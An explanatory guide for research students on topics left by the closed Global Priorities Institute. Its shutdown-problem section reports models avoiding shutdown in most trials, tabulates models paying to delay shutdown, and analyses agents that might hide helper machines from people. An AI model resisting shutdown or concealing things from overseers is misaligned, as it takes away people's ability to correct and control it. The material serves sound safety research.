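The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason in its closing statement. It said that a community of interested researchers would continue many threads of its work, and that many areas of its agendas still had substantial room for further research.

Funding may have been a reason for GPI's closure. In the same reply to lilly, Vivalt conceded that "the funding environment is not as free as it was previously", but also called lilly's account of GPI's finances misleading, and lilly apologised and corrected it. Vivalt was already leaving for personal reasons, and the philosopher Adam Bales was taking over as acting director. GPI closed eight months later, but none of this establishes why. The 2024 closure of the Future of Humanity Institute, a separate institute that had shared a building with GPI, doesn't establish the reason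 either.

It is also unclear whether the summer programme planned for 2025 took place. The Global Priorities Institute expected it to run from 15 June to 10 July, ending three weeks before the institute closed. But its web page gave two dates for the opening of applications, autumn or winter 2024 and autumn or winter 2025. The later date would have been too late for a programme in June 2025, so it was either a mistake or a sign of a postponement. The stipends were also in doubt, because they were supposed to come from the Forethought Foundation, which shut down in 2024 according to the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*.

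The scholarships had stopped taking new students before GPI closed, so the closure did not reduce the scholarships available to new applicants. It may have affected existing scholars more. A Parfit Scholar who started in autumn 2023 could have expected support until 2026 or later. An Atkinson Scholar who started then would have been switching to funding from the economics department at about the time GPI closed. GPI did not say in its closing statement who, if anyone, took over its remaining commitments.

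The closure also ended GPI's workshops. GPI had held 20, usually two a year, where students and supervisors from different universities could meet. Three online workshops drew 61 economists and 118 philosophers from outside GPI in 2020–21. GPI left a mailing list for news of any future projects that continue its mission.

### Groups and supervisors in 2026

The nearest thing to a successor is the Global Priorities Research Group, which the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) has announced for philosophical work on how individuals and institutions should allocate their resources. Andreas Mogensen, the GPI philosopher who co-wrote *Digital Minds*, leads it. In LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)*, the group advertised two four-year posts for people who had finished or nearly finished a doctorate. An ability to work on the large-scale risks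 and opportunities of AI was desirable but not essential. These are jobs, so they don't replace the Parfit Scholarship, but they should give London more philosophers who can advise on such a thesis. The new researchers will help set the group's agenda, which may differ from GPI's.

Two research organisations outside universities cover parts of the AI material. Forethought studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, according to *Nonprofits*, on the website of William MacAskill, who co-founded it. It is separate from the defunct Forethought Foundation. Rethink Priorities spent part of 2025 on a model that combines different theories of consciousness to assess whether AI systems might matter morally. It also estimated how many digital minds there could be by 2050. A student could start from either group's work, but would still need a university supervisor.

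Students can still get help finding a topic. Effective Thesis' *Resource Library* has guides to choosing a topic and a doctoral supervisor, along with articles on global priorities research and AI governance. The organisation also offers one-to-one advising, a fellowship and an eight-week accelerator. At Oxford, Research Impact Oxford puts students in small teams with experienced mentors for eight weeks, according to *Fellows*. Its subjects include AI governance and technical AI safety, and students need no earlier research experience. The programme's last listed deadline was in October 2025.

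Many people who could supervise a thesis on the Global Priorities Institute's questions already worked elsewhere before it closed. Its staff list places Thorstad and Jacob Barrett at Vanderbilt University, Christian Tarsney and Dean Spears at the University of Texas at Austin, and Jamison at the University of Exeter. Greaves was a professor at Oxford and has co-written a paper on how societies can adapt to advanced AI. For a thesis on AI and economic growth, Charles Jones at Stanford is an obvious person to read, as he has published on the trade-off between growth and existential risk. The staff list predates July 2025, so students will need to check where these people work now and whether they are taking students.

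## Judging and narrowing a listed question

A student who picks a topic because it is on the 2024 agendas relies on an argument, usually without spelling it out. It has four premises:

1. A good answer would change what someone should do with money, time or political influence.
2. GPI's staff were good at spotting questions of that kind.
3. The question is still open, and few people are working on it.
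4. This particular student can make progress on it, find a supervisor and satisfy the examiners.

### Weak points in the argument

Many listed questions may fail on the first premise. For example, a charity might fund the same AI safety research whatever philosophers concluded about universes with infinitely many people, so even an excellent thesis on the subject would give it no reason to change that funding. Foundational work does have slow effects through other people's research, but that would justify almost any topic. It is better to test the question before starting, by writing down its two most likely answers and what a particular funder or government should do under each. If the actions are the same, the student should narrow the question or drop it.

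There is also little evidence that GPI's staff chose well. They were a small group at one university, their institute grew out of one movement, and they had no agreed way to measure whether their choices turned out to be useful. But they spent almost two years on the agendas, and the philosophers among them tried to pick questions "on which good work might not otherwise be done". A student who has compared the two answers doesn't have to trust GPI's judgement very far, because they have already checked the main thing it was supposed to guarantee.

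Neglect is harder to establish, partly because publishing a list of neglected questions makes them less neglected. People also tend to answer the easiest questions first, so an entry that looks untouched two years later may be one that several people tried and gave up on. But the entries are broad, and work on one part of an entry often reveals a smaller question that nobody has answered.

Even an important and neglected question can make a poor dissertation, since examiners mark the argument and method, not the size of the problem. Effective Thesis' *Navigating Your Undergraduate or Masters Topic Choice* recommends collecting at least 20 rough questions, then scoring the promising ones on weighted factors such as importance, tractability, neglectedness and supervision. Adding up the weighted scores can give an important question a high total even when no supervisor is available, and in practice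 importance can't make up for that. The list also rightly includes learning value, since a thesis that changes nobody's priorities may still teach the student how to do research.

### How GPI chose its own projects

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) gave fellowship applicants a short guide to how it selected research. It judged each project separately on its direct impact and its effect on academia. Direct impact is how far the project would advance, or write up rigorously, a line of thought that is crucial to doing the most good. A paper can have direct impact by reaching a foundation or a ministry even if no academic ever cites it, so the journal's prestige is irrelevant to this criterion. The effect on academia is how far the project would inspire other researchers to take up a crucial issue, and here prestige matters a great deal. A paper that does badly on direct impact will usually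 do badly on academic effect too, but GPI allowed for exceptions such as survey articles and encyclopedia entries.

In a nearly identical guide for another programme, the Global Priorities Institute also distinguished prioritisation, which helps people already trying to do the most good, from advocacy, which increases their number. It mostly did prioritisation, because it thought rigorous work for people already committed also gives newcomers confidence that the project is sensible.

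Almost any paper on discounting, population ethics or growth theory is at least loosely relevant to doing good. GPI therefore looked for contributions to the most crucial issues, and an excellent paper that only added to one of these literatures would "not normally be especially high priority". For example, a thesis might prove that a familiar discounting rule follows from slightly weaker assumptions than previously known. Economists might admire it, but a government that already used the rule would go on using it as before. A less elegant thesis showing that, under the rule, preventing a disaster in 2100 is worth almost nothing could change how much the government spends on prevention.

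This advice can be risky for students, because most examiners want a solid addition to an existing literature. A sensible compromise is to start with a decision, then find a question whose answer would affect it in a literature the examiners know.

### From a line in the agenda to three theorems

GPI's philosophers listed many strategies for reducing AI risk that they wanted people to assess, and the last was "designing agents that won't resist being shut down". That is far too broad for a thesis. The agenda refers there to Elliott Thornley, then a philosopher at GPI, whose work is a good example of narrowing. (The agenda did not inspire it, since Thornley's first paper on the subject came out five months earlier.)

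In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause that press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the last requirement the problem would be trivial, because a machine that does nothing is easy to switch off. Thornley then asks a narrower question that can be answered with a proof, which is what assumptions about an agent's preferences imply that it will interfere with the button.

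The first theorem has six assumptions about the agent. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It prefers a higher chance of getting the things it prefers, and doesn't care how probability is split between things it ranks equally. It thinks at least one step ahead. It doesn't mind tampering with the button and cares only about what happens afterwards. An agent like this will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers to keep running, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers to stop.

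The second theorem implies that an agent with complete preferences is unlikely to be indifferent about when it stops. Complete preferences means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. Thornley imagines an agent that exists to discover facts and can discover zero to five of them in either a short life or a long one. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them, because each short life can be exactly as good as at most one long life. For example, if a short life with three facts is exactly as good as a long life with two, it must be worse than a long life with three. So in at least 30 pairs the agent prefers one length to the other and has a reason to interfere with the button.

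The third theorem shows that we can't rely on tampering being too much trouble for an agent. An agent that sometimes gives up a little now for more later will, in some cases, also give up something now to control the button later. A more patient agent will give up more, and unfortunately patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

These results help because an agent that never interferes must break at least one of the assumptions. An agent that can't think one step ahead would be useless. Training an agent to dislike tampering is the natural idea, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident the agent had learned such a complicated concept. Dropping the completeness assumption looked more promising.

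### Incomplete preferences and the training experiments

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. People have similar gaps in their preferences. You may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though you prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If you had valued pistachio and plain mint exactly equally, you would prefer the mint with chips to the pistachio. Thornley defines an artificial agent's preferences by its behaviour: it prefers an option if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

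Thornley argues that random choice would not make the agent resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent in the real world can never choose the length of its life outright. It can only change the odds, and an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, an agent might care only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but has a 90% chance of surviving to make the other two. Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2, so an ordinary maximiser resists. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown yields one paperclip rather than none in a short life, and three rather than two in a long one, so the agent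 allows it even though its goal isn't worthwhile.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that we need incomplete preferences. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and an agent with some concern for human preferences would take it into account. The evidence from current models is also thin. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which the three most capable of 13 models avoided shutdown 88 to 95% of the time to finish some maths problems. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in the third. But Thornley proposes incomplete preferences as a backup for when alignment fails, so it is no objection that a well-disposed agent wouldn't need them. Thorstad's point does affect how much we should be willing to give up for that backup.

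Training an agent this way may also make it much less useful. Thorstad notes that in a game where pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins, it would still choose the shorter game half the time, however many coins the longer one offered.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.) first tested the training on simple agents in small grid games. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended it to larger game-playing agents and to language models. The agent plays many rounds, and its reward shrinks each time it repeats a length. Since it can't remember earlier rounds, its best strategy is to pick a length at random and then do as well as possible within it.

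In October 2026 the researchers found that the order of the options in the prompts had partly caused some of their language-model results, and they reran the experiments. In the updated *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, four language models learned to vary their choice of length while still earning about 99% of the available score for the length they chose. The researchers then gave them a harder test, unlike anything in the training. In one example, a model writing a legal brief could put effort into cutting its chance of early shutdown from 65% to 25%. The brief would be two points worse no matter when shutdown came, but the expected score would rise from 5.1 to 5.5. Thornley's ideal agent would always refuse this trade. The table shows how often the models accepted such trades, on this test and on a version where the expected gain was small.

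| Model | Ordinary training | New training | Ordinary training, small gain | New training, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The effect is real, and added randomness alone can't explain it, because that would push the figures towards 50% and two of them fell below that. But on the main test every model still paid to delay shutdown about two thirds of the time or more. The models were also answering multiple-choice questions, and their answers may be a poor guide to what an agent does when it can actually interfere with a shutdown.

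The subject is no longer very neglected. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also analyses agents that can block or cause their own shutdown, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) is about new ways to test for shutdown behaviour. A thesis on whether incomplete preferences could solve the shutdown problem would be both late and too broad.

A smaller remaining question is whether helpers built by the agent would allow shutdown. Suppose the paperclip agent can give up one paperclip to build a second machine, which will make five paperclips whether or not the first machine is still running. If the agent counts the helper's paperclips as well as its own, building the helper yields more paperclips however long the agent runs, so the agent builds it. Nothing guarantees that the helper will allow shutdown, as one of the researchers granted in the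 online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The researcher added that an exact copy would be just as willing to shut down, and that the agent wouldn't give anything up to keep a helper secret, because it doesn't give anything up to avoid early shutdown.

The reply about secrecy seems incomplete. If people would destroy the helper when they found it, hiding it would lead to more paperclips no matter how long the agent itself lasts, so the agent may well use resources to hide it. A master's student could ask when an agent that has preferences only between lives of the same length would use resources to conceal a helper, and whether some simple extra condition would prevent this. The work needs decision theory and a few small examples, but no computing budget. The answer would matter to any company deciding whether to spend money on this kind of training.

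### Jones's model and a newer economics agenda

In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses a model to narrow the conflict between growth and existential risk to the question of when to stop using AI. In a simple version of the model, using AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can use AI for as long as it likes, then stop for good and keep the gains.

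Each further year offers 10% more consumption in exchange for a 1% risk of losing everything. Society should stop when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

where c is consumption, u(c) is the utility it gives, u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 today. The right side is 10. As people get richer, more consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the left side rises until the two are equal.

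How fast it rises depends on the utility function. With logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, society uses AI for 40 years, and consumption ends up 55 times higher with an accumulated extinction risk of about 33%. If utility instead levels off towards a maximum (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, where logarithmic utility has 1), society stops after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and an accumulated risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side is only 5, so neither society should start. When AI also saves lives, the tolerable risk goes up again, because longer lives, unlike extra consumption, don't lose their value as people get richer.

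In this version, the yearly risk is the same however long society waits before beginning. A student could instead let the risk fall with each year of safety research and work out how long each society should delay. The problem is manageable with calculus, and governments do make decisions about delay.

Before settling on such a question, an economist should also look at *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), a newer list of nine "Grand Challenges": growth, innovation, the distribution of income, the distribution of decision-making power, economic rivalry between countries (geoeconomics), the flow of information, safety, well-being, and the transition to an AI-transformed economy. Growth, inequality, power and safety are also on GPI's list. The newer list gives more prominence to geoeconomics and the transition, while GPI's economists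 gave more space to AI systems as agents with interests of their own and to general tools for comparing problems. A topic on both lists probably has more competition, but it should be easier to find a supervisor for it, especially in a department where nobody has heard of GPI.

### Checking a question's age

Some entries, including the one on self-improving AI, have become dated since November 2024. GPI's philosophers asked whether AI systems are likely to undergo recursive self-improvement, in which each generation helps to build a better one. They cited David Chalmers's 2010 paper and David Thorstad's "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", which first appeared in 2022. Thorstad argued that good ideas get harder to find, so maintaining the same rate of progress takes more and more research effort, and that one slow step can hold up all the others. When he wrote, the evidence came almost entirely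 from human research.

By late 2026, AI wrote most of the code at the leading labs and did a growing share of their research. A thesis could still ask whether AI's contributions make progress accelerate, but it is too late to ask whether AI could contribute to AI research at all. Cheap artificial researchers might make up for the falling output of each one, which weakens Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find. His argument that slow steps limit progress looks stronger, because writing an experiment's code faster doesn't shorten the weeks it may take to run. A student could ask how much of Thorstad's case holds if AI does everything in AI research except supply the computing power for experiments.

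The question about the pace of development is less dated, but the two papers that the Global Priorities Institute's philosophers cite on a pause are both from 2023, so a student should first look for what labs and governments have proposed since. One option between pausing and carrying on is to combine a pause with the compulsory tests of AI systems' abilities that the agenda lists elsewhere. Labs would stop at an agreed level of ability until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate. That requires a shared measure of ability, and any set of tests will probably miss some of what makes a system dangerous.

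A philosophy student could therefore ask how bad a shared measure can be before rivals do better with no agreement at all, which is a more precise question than whether to pause. Labs need a shared measure to check that the others are keeping their promises, but with a bad one they might stay under the limit while their systems became more dangerous in ways that the tests don't capture. An economist could model the same problem with two labs that divide their effort between measured and unmeasured abilities. Economists already have models of employees who neglect whatever their employer doesn't measure, but labs under a limit would instead put their effort into whatever the limit left out.
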